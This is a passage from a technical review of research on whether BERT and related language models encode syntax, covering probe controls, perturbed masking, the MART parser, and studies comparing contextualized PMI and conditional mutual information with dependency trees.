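Control tasks are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, presents selectivity as a baseline for probes. It notes that when selectivity is low, researchers can't tell whether a probe has relied on irrelevant patterns. Other recent studies use controls designed for a particular suspected shortcut.

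One such shortcut is position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will work when researchers patch them into the model. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state comes. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recognizing the position. Another keeps the real labels but shuffles them among the states at each position. All 50 main probes beat their shuffled versions, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect performance scores 1.

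The equivalent for prediction shifts would be to compare pairs of grammatically linked words with unlinked pairs the same distance apart. This would be stricter than only comparing the final tree with an adjacent-word baseline, because it would control for distance in each measurement.

In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) took sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but different meanings, and averaged their vectors in DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model than BERT. The average should keep what the sentences share, which is mostly syntax. Removing its direction from a sentence's vector made the sentence much less similar to others with the same structure. As a control, they removed the direction of the average for a different structure. This is a more demanding control than the random directions used in amnesic probing, because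 it is also a real syntactic direction. It generally reduced similarity less, but in the middle layers it had a strong effect under one of their two ways of representing a sentence, and they don't explain why.

They made similar averages for meaning from translations into six languages. Removing a sentence's meaning barely affected its syntactic similarity to other sentences, but removing its syntax affected its similarity in meaning more. This suggests the model keeps the two partly separate, and that an edit meant to change only syntax may still change meaning.

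Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, tested their method on an artificial language whose structure they knew. They wanted to separate what a network represents about a word, such as "walk", from what it represents about a class, such as verbs, and from anything specific to the combination, "walk" as a verb. To avoid mistaking noise for structure, they split the data in half and counted only structure that appeared in both halves. They also compared the overlap between components with the overlap expected from random directions.

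In some versions of the artificial language, the combinations had no special properties. Networks with a nonlinear layer often represented them anyway, in small amounts. The method detected them in 45% of these runs, compared with a normal false-alarm rate of 5%. Separately, Houghton and colleagues put known components directly into a set of vectors and recovered them almost exactly, so they attribute the result to the networks and not to the measurement. A probe can therefore find real structure in a network's vectors that was never in the language the network learned from.

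## Perturbed masking and the effect of one word on another's prediction, 2020

In 2020, Wu and colleagues avoided the doubts about trained probes by using perturbed masking, which doesn't require training a probe. The method hides words in BERT's input one and two at a time, measures how much each word affects the model's output at every other word, and builds syntax trees from the results.

Rosa and Mareček (2019) anticipated perturbed masking in *Inducing Syntactic Trees from BERT Representations*, where they deleted words from sentences and measured how far the hidden vectors of the other words moved. They expected deleting an adjective to have less effect than deleting the main verb, which leaves the sentence ungrammatical. According to Wu and colleagues, they then built trees by adding simple heuristics to a right-chain parse, in which each word depends on the next one. Perturbed masking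 was the first full method to build its trees directly from the effects of individual words on each other's predictions.

### Filling the impact matrix

To find the effect of "Denver" on "flight" in "I prefer the morning flight through Denver", the method first masks "flight", runs BERT and saves the hidden vector at that position. It then masks "Denver" as well, runs BERT again, and compares the new vector at "flight" with the saved one. In general, the impact of word j on word i is:

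f(i, j) = d( H(x∖{i})_i , H(x∖{i, j})_i )

Here H(x∖{i})_i is the vector at position i when only word i is masked, H(x∖{i, j})_i is the vector there when word j is masked too, and d measures the difference between them. Repeating this for every pair of words fills the impact matrix. The matrix isn't symmetric, because f(flight, Denver) is a change at "flight" and f(Denver, flight) is a change at "Denver".

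Wu and colleagues tried two versions of d. The first is the Euclidean distance between the two vectors. The second converts each vector into a predicted distribution, then takes the actual word's probability with one word masked and subtracts its probability with both masked. When a word is split into pieces, the method averages the effect on that word over its pieces and treats the pieces as having a single effect on other words.

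"Perturbed Masking" illustrates its matrix of word-to-word effects with a sentence about "social media transitions on Capitol Hill" that ends "this will be a little different". Masking "different" strongly affected the words just before it, which depend on it in the treebank (a collection of sentences parsed by linguists). "Media" and "on" are both next to "transitions", but the effects between "media" and "transitions" were much larger than those between "on" and "transitions", as expected if BERT treats "social media transitions" as a phrase. However, "media" is also far more related in meaning to "transitions" than "on" is, so the example doesn't show whether the difference comes from grammar or from association.

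### Dependency trees

Wu and colleagues treated each impact as the strength of a possible link and used two standard algorithms to search for the tree with the largest total strength. The Chu-Liu/Edmonds algorithm first links each word to its strongest head. If these links form a loop, it breaks the loop where doing so lowers the total least. The Eisner algorithm combines the best trees for short stretches of the sentence into trees for longer ones, and considers only trees whose links don't cross when drawn above the sentence.

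The tests used the smaller BERT on two sets of sentences. WSJ10-U has 7,422 *Wall Street Journal* sentences of at most ten words, and PUD has 1,000 sentences with no length limit. The figures are UAS, in per cent.

| Parse | WSJ10-U | PUD |
|---|---|---|
| Right-chain (each word's head is the next word) | 49.5 | 35.0 |
| Left-chain (each word's head is the previous word) | 20.6 | 10.7 |
| BERT with random weights | 16.9 | 10.2 |
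| Eisner, vector distance | 58.6 | 41.7 |
| Eisner, probability change | 52.7 | 34.1 |
| Chu-Liu/Edmonds, vector distance | 51.5 | 33.2 |

The large lead over random weights shows that the matrix reflects something BERT learned in training, but a model that had learned only that neighbouring words help predict each other would probably beat random weights too. Right-chain is therefore the more informative comparison, and the best version beats it by 9.1 points on the short sentences and 6.7 on PUD. Wu and colleagues conclude that the relations BERT has learned are mostly simple and local.

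Only one of the three versions beats right-chain on PUD. Replacing Eisner with Chu-Liu/Edmonds lowers its score there by 8.5 points, which is more than its lead over right-chain. The Eisner algorithm rules out crossing links, which are rare in English, so it supplies some knowledge of English grammar that doesn't have to come from BERT.

The algorithms also received the correct root of each sentence from the treebank. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this may raise the scores slightly, and they gave the baselines the root as well. But the root helps a tree-building algorithm more than it helps a fixed rule such as "choose the next word". Once the root of a tree is known, the direction of every link follows, because all links lead back to the root. The UAS figures are therefore little evidence of whether the impact matrix itself can distinguish a head from its dependent. The root isn't enough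 to produce a good tree, though, since the BERT with random weights also had it and still produced poor trees.

### "On" or "Sunday"

Wu and colleagues argue that UAS understates what BERT has learned, because some of the trees that disagree with the treebank are valid analyses. Their example is "It closed on Sunday." The treebank makes "Sunday" the head of "on Sunday", while the tree from BERT makes "on" the head, as some other annotation schemes do.

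To allow for this, the paper also reports UUAS, which ignores the direction of links, and the more lenient neutral edge direction (NED). NED accepts a word's proposed head if it is the correct head, the head of that head, or one of the word's own dependents. Suppose the tree from BERT attaches "It" and "on" to "closed", and "Sunday" to "on". It scores one out of three in UAS, two out of three in UUAS, and three out of three in NED. Right-chain gets the heads of "It" and "on" right, so it scores two out of three in UAS, higher than BERT's reasonable analysis. The treebank's conventions generally favour right-chain because they make words like "the" and "on" depend on a noun that usually comes soon after.

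| Score on PUD | Eisner, vector distance | Right-chain | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAS | 41.7 | 35.0 | 6.7 |
| UUAS | 52.1 | 39.9 | 12.2 |
| NED | 69.6 | 41.2 | 28.4 |

The growing lead fits the argument that many disagreements concern which word is the head. UUAS is better evidence than NED, because NED also counts real mistakes as correct. In the Denver sentence, for example, "prefer" would count as a correct head of "the", since "prefer" is the head of "flight". Wu and colleagues inspected the disagreements by hand, but they give only this one example and don't say how many were valid. Scoring the same trees against a treebank that makes prepositions heads would have been a more direct test.

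### Vectors or probabilities

The best results come from measuring the distance between hidden vectors, before BERT's output layer turns them into probabilities. When Wu and colleagues instead measured the change in the actual word's probability, UAS fell to 34.1 on PUD, slightly below the right-chain baseline. On WSJ10-U, the probability version still beat right-chain, but by only 3.2 points. The best results therefore show that shifts in a word's vector partly follow syntax, but they are weaker evidence about the predicted distribution.

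The probability version is a crude measure, so this result doesn't show that predictions contain less syntax than vectors. A fall from 0.9 to 0.8 counts ten times as much as a fall from 0.01 to almost zero, even though the second change practically rules the word out. Since the algorithms maximize a total score, links between hard-to-predict words have little influence on the tree. CPMI, a later measure, avoids this problem by using a log ratio. The probability version also misses any shift in probability among the alternatives to the actual word.

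Wu and colleagues didn't test a distance between whole distributions, such as the Jensen-Shannon divergence that local affinity uses, though later accounts can suggest that they did. For example, *Using Roark-Hollingshead Distance to Probe BERT's Syntactic Competence* (Niu, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes the second option as "an information-theoretic difference in distributions".

Vector distance may also have an unfair advantage. A word's vector could encode that the word beside it is now a mask, even if this barely changes any prediction. This would raise the impact of neighbouring words, and since many correct links join neighbours, the trees would improve. Comparing the two measures on word pairs equally far apart in the sentence would help settle this.

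### Constituents

For constituents, Wu and colleagues wrote a parser that cuts the sentence in two, then cuts each part, and continues until only single words remain. They called it MART. It looks for a cut where words have large effects on others in the same part and small effects on words in the other part. If A and B are the two parts, it chooses the cut that maximizes:

mean impact within A + mean impact within B − mean impact of A on B − mean impact of B on A

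After each cut, the parser also groups everything that follows the first word of the right-hand part into a constituent. This builds in a preference for right-branching trees, which suits English. Wu and colleagues included it for a fair comparison with ON-LSTM, a network designed to learn tree structure, whose parser has the same preference. They report that F1 fell by only 0.9 without it.

On PTB23, a standard *Wall Street Journal* test set, MART's F1 was 42.1, compared with 39.8 for a baseline that always branches right and 49.4 for the best layer of ON-LSTM. The percentage of constituents of each type that the parser found shows where MART's small lead over the baseline comes from.

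| Constituent | MART | Always branching right | ON-LSTM, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun phrase | 44.6 | 25.0 | 61.4 |
| Prepositional phrase | 50.6 | 42.4 | 55.4 |
| Verb phrase | 47.0 | 71.8 | 51.9 |
| Clause | 66.1 | 74.2 | 54.2 |
| Subordinate clause | 51.9 | 68.8 | 15.4 |

MART's results for noun phrases are better evidence of BERT's contribution than its results for subordinate clauses. Noun phrases make up 38.5% of all constituents, and MART found nearly 20 points more of them than the rule of always branching right, so BERT must have contributed something. Wu and colleagues emphasize MART's large lead over ON-LSTM on subordinate clauses, and suggest that BERT learned about clauses from training on long passages, but always branching right finds even more of these clauses without a model.

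In *On the Branching Bias of Syntax Extracted from Pre-trained Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested how much of MART's score comes from the parser's branching bias. They trained one BERT on ordinary English and another on English with the word order reversed, which turns right-branching trees into left-branching ones. An unbiased parser should do about equally well on both. MART's F1 was 35.8 on ordinary English and 19.5 on reversed English. When they gave it random numbers in place of BERT's, it still scored 26.1 and 15.4. An unbiased parser using BERT's hidden vectors scored 24.9 and 25.2, so the bias seems to come from MART, not BERT.

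These scores are lower than the original ones, partly because Li and colleagues trained on much less text and calculated F1 over the whole corpus instead of sentence by sentence. BERT still scored 9.7 points above the random result on ordinary English and 4.1 points above it on reversed English. But the 35.8 on ordinary English equals the score they got by always branching right.

Niu and colleagues found that MART's trees for PTB23 resemble right-branching trees (56.1 F1) more than the treebank's trees (42.1). They also replaced BERT's vectors with random ones, which lowered the score against the treebank to 29.7. Using distances calculated from the correct trees instead raised it only to 50.1, so the parser did poorly even with information from the answers. BERT's 42.1 is about three-fifths of the way from the random score to 50.1, which makes it look better than the comparison with right-branching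 trees does.

The method did worse in another test by Niu and colleagues. If impact follows constituents, two neighbouring words should affect each other less when the boundary between them is higher in the tree, so the researchers expected a strong negative correlation between impact and boundary height. The correlations they found were weak and positive, averaging about 0.2 to 0.26 on PTB23. One possible reason is that a dependency link can cross a major boundary. In "dogs bark", the subject and the verb phrase are separate constituents, but "dogs" depends directly on "bark". The impact matrix may be better suited to dependencies than to constituents, as Li and Lu (2023) suggest in *Contextual Distortion Reveals Constituency*.

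### Documents and sentiment

Wu and colleagues also applied the method to whole documents. They divided scientific abstracts into clause-like units and masked whole units instead of words, averaging the vectors within each one. This time they didn't provide the root. The trees had a UAS of about 34, far above the 6.3 for a BERT with random weights but below the 41.5 for always attaching a unit to the one before it. With the Eisner algorithm, the method found 61.6% of the links between neighbouring units, but only 7.3% of those with one unit in between. These results give little evidence that the method detects document structure beyond a tendency for neighbouring units to be related. Masking whole units also differs greatly from BERT's training, so the test may underestimate the model.

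The last experiment tested whether BERT's trees are useful, even where they differ from linguists' trees. The task was to judge the sentiment towards a particular thing in a sentence, called the target. For example, the sentiment in "I hated their fajitas, but their salads were great" is negative towards the fajitas and positive towards the salads. Wu and colleagues took an existing network that gives more weight to words close to the target in a dependency tree, and replaced the parser's trees with BERT's. They chose the word that the others affected most as the root, and favoured short links.

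On laptop reviews, accuracy was 76.0% with BERT's trees, 76.1% with the parser's and 74.4% with a chain. On restaurant reviews, all three were between 80.8% and 81.2%, and using the distance in the sentence instead of a tree gave 81.1%. The choice of tree barely mattered there, so the restaurant result can't show that BERT's trees are good. The laptop result is more encouraging, but the test set is small. *Does syntax matter?* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2021) lists 638 laptop test examples, so the 1.6-point lead of BERT's trees over the chain is about ten examples.

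Dai and colleagues repeated the experiment with three sentiment networks and with trees from both BERT and RoBERTa. The parser's trees usually did better than the two models' trees, which performed about as well as the chains. Even with the network that Wu and colleagues had used, BERT's trees were 2 points behind the parser's on laptop reviews. The method differed from the original, since Dai and colleagues used Chu-Liu/Edmonds, the weaker algorithm in the original tests, and vectors from BERT's 11th layer. They also found that about 70% of the links in the trees from BERT and RoBERTa joined neighbouring words, compared with about 50% in the parser's.

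The trees became more useful when Dai and colleagues first trained RoBERTa further on the sentiment task. They then beat the parser's trees by about 1.1 points on average, and only about half of their links joined neighbouring words. In the Twitter data, the further training reduced the average tree distance between the target and words expressing sentiment from 5.4 to 3.6, compared with 4.3 in the parser's trees. A tree can evidently help a sentiment classifier by placing opinion words near their targets, whether or not it describes the grammar well.

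### Does BERT have a syntax of its own?

Reviewers of the original paper were concerned that the trees were barely better than simple baselines. Wu and colleagues replied that close agreement with human annotations shouldn't be expected, because nothing in the method pushes BERT towards them. In their view, the trees show a "natural" syntax that BERT acquired from plain text, and the scores are a lower bound on how much syntax it has learned. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of research on the model, offers a similar interpretation, that BERT learns some syntax but it isn't very similar to linguists' annotations.

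The lower-bound argument is reasonable. Hewitt and Manning's trained probe recovered 79.8% of undirected links from the smaller BERT, compared with 52.1% here. The test sentences were different, and the probe had learned from labelled trees, but the gap is too large to treat the impact matrix as a full account of what BERT encodes. Li and Lu used the same model without training anything and reached an F1 of 49.0 on the test where MART scored 42.1. They edited whole phrases instead of pairs of words, for instance by hiding a phrase's surroundings or moving the phrase to the front of the sentence. Like Wu and colleagues, they compared hidden vectors.

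The claim about a natural syntax is weaker. If every disagreement with the treebank can count as BERT's own analysis, no score could show that the trees are wrong, so the claim needs independent evidence that they are consistent or useful. The "on Sunday" example is initial evidence of consistency, but the sentiment results provide little evidence of usefulness.

### Later uses

Taktasheva, Mikhailov and Artemova (2021), in *Shaking Syntactic Trees on the Sesame Street*, used perturbed masking to test how much word order matters. They compared the syntactic trees obtained from multilingual models based on BERT and BART for original and reordered sentences in English, Swedish and Russian. Changing the order within a phrase, as in "He did not go school to yesterday", or moving whole clauses generally affected the trees' accuracy much less than shuffling all the words. The models may recover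 the intended structure from a damaged sentence, or the trees may depend mainly on which words are associated and roughly how close they are.

Others have used the impact matrix without claiming that it reveals syntax. In *Effective Unsupervised Constrained Text Generation based on Perturbed Masking*, Fu, Ou and colleagues (2022) used it to decide which word to edit when turning keywords into a sentence or paraphrasing one. Their program tends to choose the word with the least effect on its two neighbours, on the assumption that it fits badly. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether an effect comes from grammar or association.

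Surveys such as *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) still present the method as a standard example of probing without a trained classifier. The method's main drawback is the number of model runs, which grows with the square of the sentence length. Li, Lin and colleagues (2023) raise the same concern about using parameter-free probing to divide Chinese text into words, where repeated model runs slow training.

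## Whether words that predict each other are grammatically linked, 2021–2026

Perturbed masking treats the words that most affect a word's prediction as its likely grammatical partners, without a particular theory of why they should be. An older hypothesis offers a reason, which is that grammatical links join the words that carry the most information about each other. In 2021, two groups tested this hypothesis with BERT in similar experiments. Many of their numbers agree, but one group concluded that statistical dependence is a poor guide to grammar, while the other concluded that the two correspond closely.

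### Mutual information between words

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(x; y) = ln( p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ) = ln( p(x | y) / p(x) )

If "flew" appears in one in 1,000 sentences overall but in one in 100 sentences that contain "ravens", the PMI of the two words is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. PMI is zero for unrelated words and negative for words that appear together less often than they would by chance.

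Yuret (1998) built a language model on this idea in *Discovery of Linguistic Relations Using Lexical Attraction*. In the model, each word depends on one other word, and the links can't cross or form loops. The information in a sentence is the information in its separate words, plus the information needed to describe the links, minus the mutual information between linked words. Describing the links takes a roughly constant amount of information per word, so the best analysis is the one whose links have the most mutual information.

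In 2019, Futrell and colleagues found some support for the hypothesis. They grouped words by part of speech, and grammatically linked pairs had higher mutual information on average than unlinked pairs the same distance apart. But a higher average isn't enough to parse a sentence accurately. A ten-word sentence has 9 linked pairs and 36 unlinked ones, so a few strong associations among the unlinked pairs can put wrong links in the parse tree.

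### Contextualized PMI

PMI also does not depend on the rest of the sentence. *Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence* (Hoover, Sordoni and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with "I see that the crows retreated" and "The mongoose pursued by crows retreated". "Crows" is the subject of "retreated" only in the first sentence, but the PMI of the two words is the same in both.

Their solution was contextualized PMI (CPMI), which they calculate with a masked language model. To find the CPMI of "realistic" and "theory" in "That theory is realistic", they mask "realistic" and record the probability that BERT gives it. Then they mask "theory" too and record the probability again. If C is the rest of the sentence, with both words hidden, the score is:

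CPMI(w_i; w_j) = ln( p(w_i | w_j, C) / p(w_i | C) )

Suppose BERT gives "realistic" a probability of 0.004 when "theory" is visible and 0.001 when it isn't. The CPMI is ln 4, or about 1.4 nats. The probability version of perturbed masking would instead give the difference between the two probabilities, 0.003.

When BERT splits a word into pieces, Hoover and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the pieces, each given the ones before it. CPMI should in theory be the same in both directions, but BERT's training doesn't guarantee this, so they add the two scores for each pair. Using only one direction made little difference to their results.

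### From CPMI to the average shift

CPMI concerns only the word that actually occurred, but it has a close connection to shifts in the whole predicted distribution. Let the word at position i vary, and average its CPMI with w_j over the model's predictions when w_j is visible:

Σ_w p(w | w_j, C) · ln( p(w | w_j, C) / p(w | C) ) = KL( p(· | w_j, C) ‖ p(· | C) )

When a prediction shift is measured as the KL divergence between the predictions at i with and without w_j, it equals an average contextualized pointwise mutual information (CPMI). Kajikawa and colleagues use the same identity to estimate memory load from BERT.

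The next step is to let the word at position j vary too, and average the shift over all the words v that might appear there:

Σ_v p(v | C) · KL( p(· | v, C) ‖ p(· | C) ) = I(X_i; X_j | C)

The average shift equals the conditional mutual information of the two positions, the information one gives about the other once the rest of the sentence is known. This equality requires all the predictions to come from one joint distribution. The prediction with j masked must equal the average of the predictions for every possible word at j, weighted by how likely each word is. BERT learns each prediction separately, so this may not hold. If it doesn't, the average shift exceeds the mutual information by the KL divergence between the weighted average and BERT's actual prediction.

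Calculating the mutual information between positions exactly takes many model runs. Wang, Sharma and Li (2026), in *Neural Estimation of Pairwise Mutual Information in Masked Discrete Sequence Models*, put every vocabulary item into every position in turn, which takes 1 + N·|V| runs for N positions and |V| items. An 81-cell Sudoku grid with nine digits needs 730 runs, while a seven-word sentence with BERT's 30,000-item vocabulary would need about 210,000. Wang and colleagues applied the method to Sudoku and proteins, and trained a small network to estimate the results with less computation. Using these estimates to choose nearly independent cells to fill in together, they solved 63.6% of a set of hard puzzles in about 15 runs each, compared with 61.6% in about 54 runs when filling in one cell at a time. Mutual information calculated from a masked model's predictions can therefore reflect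 real constraints, at least in a game with strict rules.

### Why predictable words shift little

Conditional mutual information is also a reduction in uncertainty:

I(X_i; X_j | C) = H(X_i | C) − H(X_i | X_j, C)

H is the entropy, −Σ p ln p, which is zero when the model is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more words. Since entropy can't be negative, the average shift at position i can't exceed the entropy there before the model saw the word at j.

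If BERT gives "of" a probability of 0.99 and "for" 0.01, the entropy is about 0.056 nats, and revealing the word at another position can't shift the distribution by more than that on average. If 1,000 words are equally likely, the limit is 6.9 nats. Because mutual information is symmetric, the uncertainty at j also limits the average shift. Revealing a word that the model could already guess therefore has little effect on average.

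Individual shifts can be much larger than the limit. If a rare word at j made "for" certain, the shift would be ln 100, or 4.6 nats. But words with this effect can fill position j at most 1% of the time, or "for" would have had a higher probability to begin with. Similarly, a word's CPMI with any other word can't exceed −ln p(w_i | C), so a word that the model predicts with probability 0.9 from C has a CPMI of at most 0.105 nats.

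*Focus on the Core* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) hid parts of the context from a masked diffusion model and recorded how much its confidence in each token fell. In the paper's example, confidence in words like "for" and "she" barely changed, while confidence in some numbers and names collapsed. As expected, hiding half the context lowered confidence more for words such as names and numbers (by 0.10) than for words such as prepositions (by 0.05) over 500 samples. The paper didn't measure entropy, and confidence in prepositions may also fall less because the words that remain visible are enough to predict them.

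This makes small shifts hard to use as evidence against grammatical knowledge. A model may predict "of" with certainty because it has learned the grammar. An algorithm that builds trees by maximizing total mutual information also has little information for attaching a predictable word, because all of that word's links are weak. Dividing each shift by the uncertainty at its position would make words easier to compare, but neither group did this.

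### Trees from CPMI

Hoover and colleagues calculated CPMI for every pair of words within each of 1,700 *Wall Street Journal* sentences, then used the Eisner algorithm to find each sentence's tree with the highest total CPMI. They ignored the direction of links and did not supply the root. For comparison, they built trees from Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word the same vector in every context. The table shows the percentage of correct links that each method found.

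| Method | All links (UUAS) | Links between neighbours | Longer links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tree | 22 | 34 | 10 |
| Linking neighbours | 49 | 100 | 0 |
| Word2Vec | 39 | 59 | 19 |
| BERT base | 46 | 72 | 21 |
| BERT large | 47 | 81 | 13 |
| DistilBERT | 48 | 72 | 24 |
| XLNet base | 45 | 66 | 25 |

None of the models beats the adjacent-word baseline. BERT base scores 7 points higher than Word2Vec overall, but most of this lead comes from links between neighbouring words. It finds only 21% of longer links, compared with 19% for Word2Vec, which does not use the rest of the sentence. Of the longer links BERT base predicts, 27% are correct, compared with 19% for Word2Vec.

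Hoover and colleagues included another control, a random tree whose links have the same lengths as those in the correct tree. It scores 37%, and BERT base scores 9 points higher even though it isn't given the link lengths. So CPMI contains some information about which words are grammatically linked, beyond their usual distance apart.

They chose to treat a strongly negative CPMI as a reason not to link two words. Ignoring the sign raised BERT base from 46% to 49% and DistilBERT from 48% to 50%, but doing so is hard to justify from the original hypothesis because it links words that make each other less likely.

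Hoover and colleagues found little evidence that low scores came from poor language models rather than a weak connection between grammar and prediction. Trees were hardly any better for sentences that a model predicted well. When they tested a BERT at different points in its training, its trees were best after about 100,000 steps, but its predictions kept improving until about a million. They also tested networks designed to learn hierarchical structure, one of which had also been trained to reconstruct syntax trees. These scored 44% and 45%, about the same as the 44% for an ordinary network of the same type.

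### Parts of speech instead of words

One explanation for the low scores is that words carry too much meaning. "Ravens" may predict "nests" strongly even when the two have no direct grammatical link. If this explanation is right, parts of speech should give better trees, because they leave out most of this meaning.

Hoover and colleagues trained a small probe to predict the part of speech at each position from the model's last layer. They calculated CPMI from the probability of the correct tag instead of the word. BERT base scored 48%, only 2 points higher than with words, and BERT large fell to 45%. XLNet base fell from 45% to 36%. With a probe designed to discard information other than part of speech from the vectors, BERT base scored 41%.

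The result counts against the idea that word meaning hides a strong grammatical signal, but it doesn't rule it out. The part of speech of a missing word is often obvious from the words beside it, so by the entropy argument, other words can have little effect on the prediction. The method still depends on the actual words in the context, since only the prediction uses tags. It also uses a trained probe, which CPMI was meant to avoid.

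### Relations, models and languages

CPMI does better on some grammatical relations than on others. The table shows the percentage of links that CPMI finds for four relations, counting links of all lengths.

| Relation | Example | BERT large | XLNet base | Word2Vec | Linking neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb and a verb that completes it | wants – leave, in "wants to leave" | 24 | 43 | 26 | 7 |
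| Verb and object | prefer – flight | 37 | 47 | 35 | 21 |
| Joined words | cats – dogs, in "cats and dogs" | 12 | 28 | 29 | 3 |
| Determiner and noun | the – flight | 52 | 53 | 41 | 52 |

All three models find many more objects than the adjacent-word baseline, but BERT large is only 2 points better than Word2Vec. For joined words, Word2Vec does as well as XLNet, so the models may only be detecting that words like "cats" and "dogs" are related. XLNet scores 17 points higher than Word2Vec for verbs like "wants" and "leave", which is the clearest evidence that context matters. For every relation, though, each model finds less than half of the links between non-adjacent words.

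The difference between BERT and XLNet probably comes from their training. BERT hides only 15% of tokens, so a word's neighbours are usually visible and provide most of the information needed to predict it. XLNet learns to predict words in random orders, so it must often use more distant words when the neighbours are hidden. The reported precision and recall imply that about 60% of the links in BERT base's trees join neighbours, compared with about 55% for XLNet base and 72% for BERT large. In the correct trees, 49% do. The models agreed with each other on only 25–48% of links, so a CPMI tree partly reflects how a particular model learned to predict.

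Hoover and colleagues also tested a multilingual BERT on the same 1,000 sentences in 20 languages. CPMI beat the adjacent-word baseline in six of them, all Western European, with the largest lead in German (46% to 42%). It tied in Czech and Russian and did worse in the other twelve, scoring 34% against a baseline of 48% in Japanese and 42% against 56% in Thai. The amount of training text in each language may explain some of these differences. On the English sentences, CPMI scored 43%, compared with 52% for perturbed masking's vector distances, though the two tests used different versions of BERT.

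### Averaging over possible words

Zhang and Hashimoto (2021), in *On the Inductive Bias of Masked Language Modeling*, measured the conditional mutual information itself. In "That theory is realistic", CPMI depends on how well "theory" predicts "realistic", whereas conditional mutual information depends on how strongly the noun and the adjective constrain each other in "That ___ is ___", whichever words fill the blanks.

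They had a theoretical reason to prefer it. Words in a text are related partly because they share a topic, and this could hide the direct relations between them. But if the rest of the sentence reveals the topic, conditioning on it removes most of the problem. If Z is the topic, they prove that:

I(X_i; X_j | C) − I(X_i; X_j | Z, C) ≤ 2 H(Z | C)

When the other words make the topic certain, the right-hand side is zero, and a shared topic can't inflate the score. But a short sentence may leave the topic quite uncertain. The argument also concerns direct statistical relations, which needn't be grammatical.

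Trying all 30,000 words at each position would take too long, so Zhang and Hashimoto used Gibbs sampling:

1. Mask positions i and j.
2. Draw a word for i from BERT's prediction and insert it.
3. Draw a word for j from BERT's prediction given the new word at i, and insert it.
4. Draw a new word for i given the one at j, and continue in this way for 2,000 steps.

This produces a long list of word pairs that are plausible together according to BERT. For each pair, the researchers take the log probability of the word at i given the word at j, then subtract the log of the i word's average probability over the sampled words for j. They average these differences to get the estimate.

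The estimator doesn't use BERT's prediction with j masked, so it avoids one source of inconsistency. It still assumes that the sampled pairs accurately represent real language, which is doubtful if BERT's predictions at the two positions are inconsistent with each other. It is also slow. For a 24-word sentence, which has 276 pairs of words, the estimator requires over half a million sampling steps, while CPMI requires 300 runs of the model.

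### Why the two studies disagree

Zhang and Hashimoto's trees scored 58.7%, well above the 46% that Hoover and colleagues reported for BERT base. The trees also beat Klein and Manning's 2004 unsupervised parser, which scored 55.9% in Zhang and Hashimoto's test. Zhang and Hashimoto concluded that statistical dependencies correspond closely to syntax.

Each group also tested some of the other's conditions. Hoover and colleagues ran CPMI on the 389 sentences of at most ten words that Zhang and Hashimoto had used. Zhang and Hashimoto tested CPMI, which they call conditional PMI, and tried 200 longer sentences. The scores are UUAS, in per cent.

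| Sentences | Study | Linking neighbours | CPMI | Conditional mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 of all lengths | Hoover and colleagues | 49 | 46 | Not tested |
| 389 of at most 10 words | Hoover and colleagues | 53 | 52 | Not tested |
| The same 389 | Zhang and Hashimoto | 54.1 | 52.4 | 58.7 |
| 200 averaging 24 words | Zhang and Hashimoto | 47.7 | 44.8 | 50.6 |

On the same sentences, CPMI gave both groups almost the same score, slightly below the adjacent-word baseline. Short sentences therefore account for around 6 points of the nearly 13-point gap between the headline results, and averaging over possible words accounts for the other 6.

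Only the second is evidence about grammar, because short sentences are easier for every method. Even a random tree with the right link lengths scores 51% on the 389 sentences. Averaging raises the score nearly as much on the 200 longer sentences (5.9 points) as on the short ones (6.3), so the benefit is real. It moves the score from just below the baseline to 4.6 points above it on the short sentences and 2.9 points above it on the longer ones.

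These leads are small. The 200 sentences contain about 4,600 links, so 2.9 points is about 135 links. Zhang and Hashimoto's margins of error cover variation between random seeds, but not the effect of choosing different sentences. Part of the gain may also be unrelated to averaging over words. Mutual information counts words that make each other less likely as well as words that make each other more likely, and Hoover and colleagues gained about 2 points on the short sentences just by ignoring the sign of CPMI.

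The comparison with Klein and Manning's parser is less reliable. Zhang and Hashimoto retrained the parser, and their version did much worse than the 63.7% Klein and Manning reported on short sentences. The original score covers a larger set of sentences, and the annotations may have differed, so it isn't clear which score is the fairer standard. The comparison favours the older parser in one respect, because that parser was given the correct part of speech for every word, while BERT received only the text.

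### Which links benefit from averaging

Zhang and Hashimoto also compared their trees with the adjacent-word baseline on 5,000 other sentences, one grammatical relation at a time. Conditional mutual information found 59% of the links between verbs and their objects, compared with 30% for the baseline. It also did better on words joined by a conjunction (43% vs. 8%) and on pairs of verbs like "wants" and "leave" (48% vs. 10%). It did worse on the possessive "'s" (72% vs. 98%), parts of numbers (51% vs. 93%), and prepositions and the words they modify (56% vs. 66%).

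The losses are mostly as expected from the limit on the average shift. A possessive "'s" is often easy to guess, so its mutual information with every other word is low and the algorithm may attach it to the wrong word. Exceptions include words like "that" and "because" when they introduce a clause, for which conditional mutual information found 31% of the links and the baseline only 9%.

Zhang and Hashimoto suggest that some of the errors are differences in definition. In one of their examples, the tree links "or" to "either" instead of to one of the nouns it joins. The two words do depend on each other, and linguists don't all agree on how to analyse phrases with "or". But this explanation also partly supports Hoover and colleagues' case. If "either" and "or" predict each other strongly and the grammar doesn't link them directly, then mutual information and grammatical dependency are different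 things, even though they often coincide.

Jian and Reddy (2022), in *Syntactic Substitutability as Unsupervised Dependency Syntax*, suggest why averaging helps. They argue that scores from a single sentence can reflect any connection between its particular words, such as similar meanings or a shared referent. A grammatical relation should remain when another word of the same kind replaces one of the two. In "the kids run in a park", for instance, "girls" can replace "kids" without changing the structure. They used BERT to generate replacements and averaged its attention weights over the resulting sentences. In sentences where other words separate the subject from its verb, this method found 79.5% of the subject-verb links, compared with 8.9% for an earlier method.

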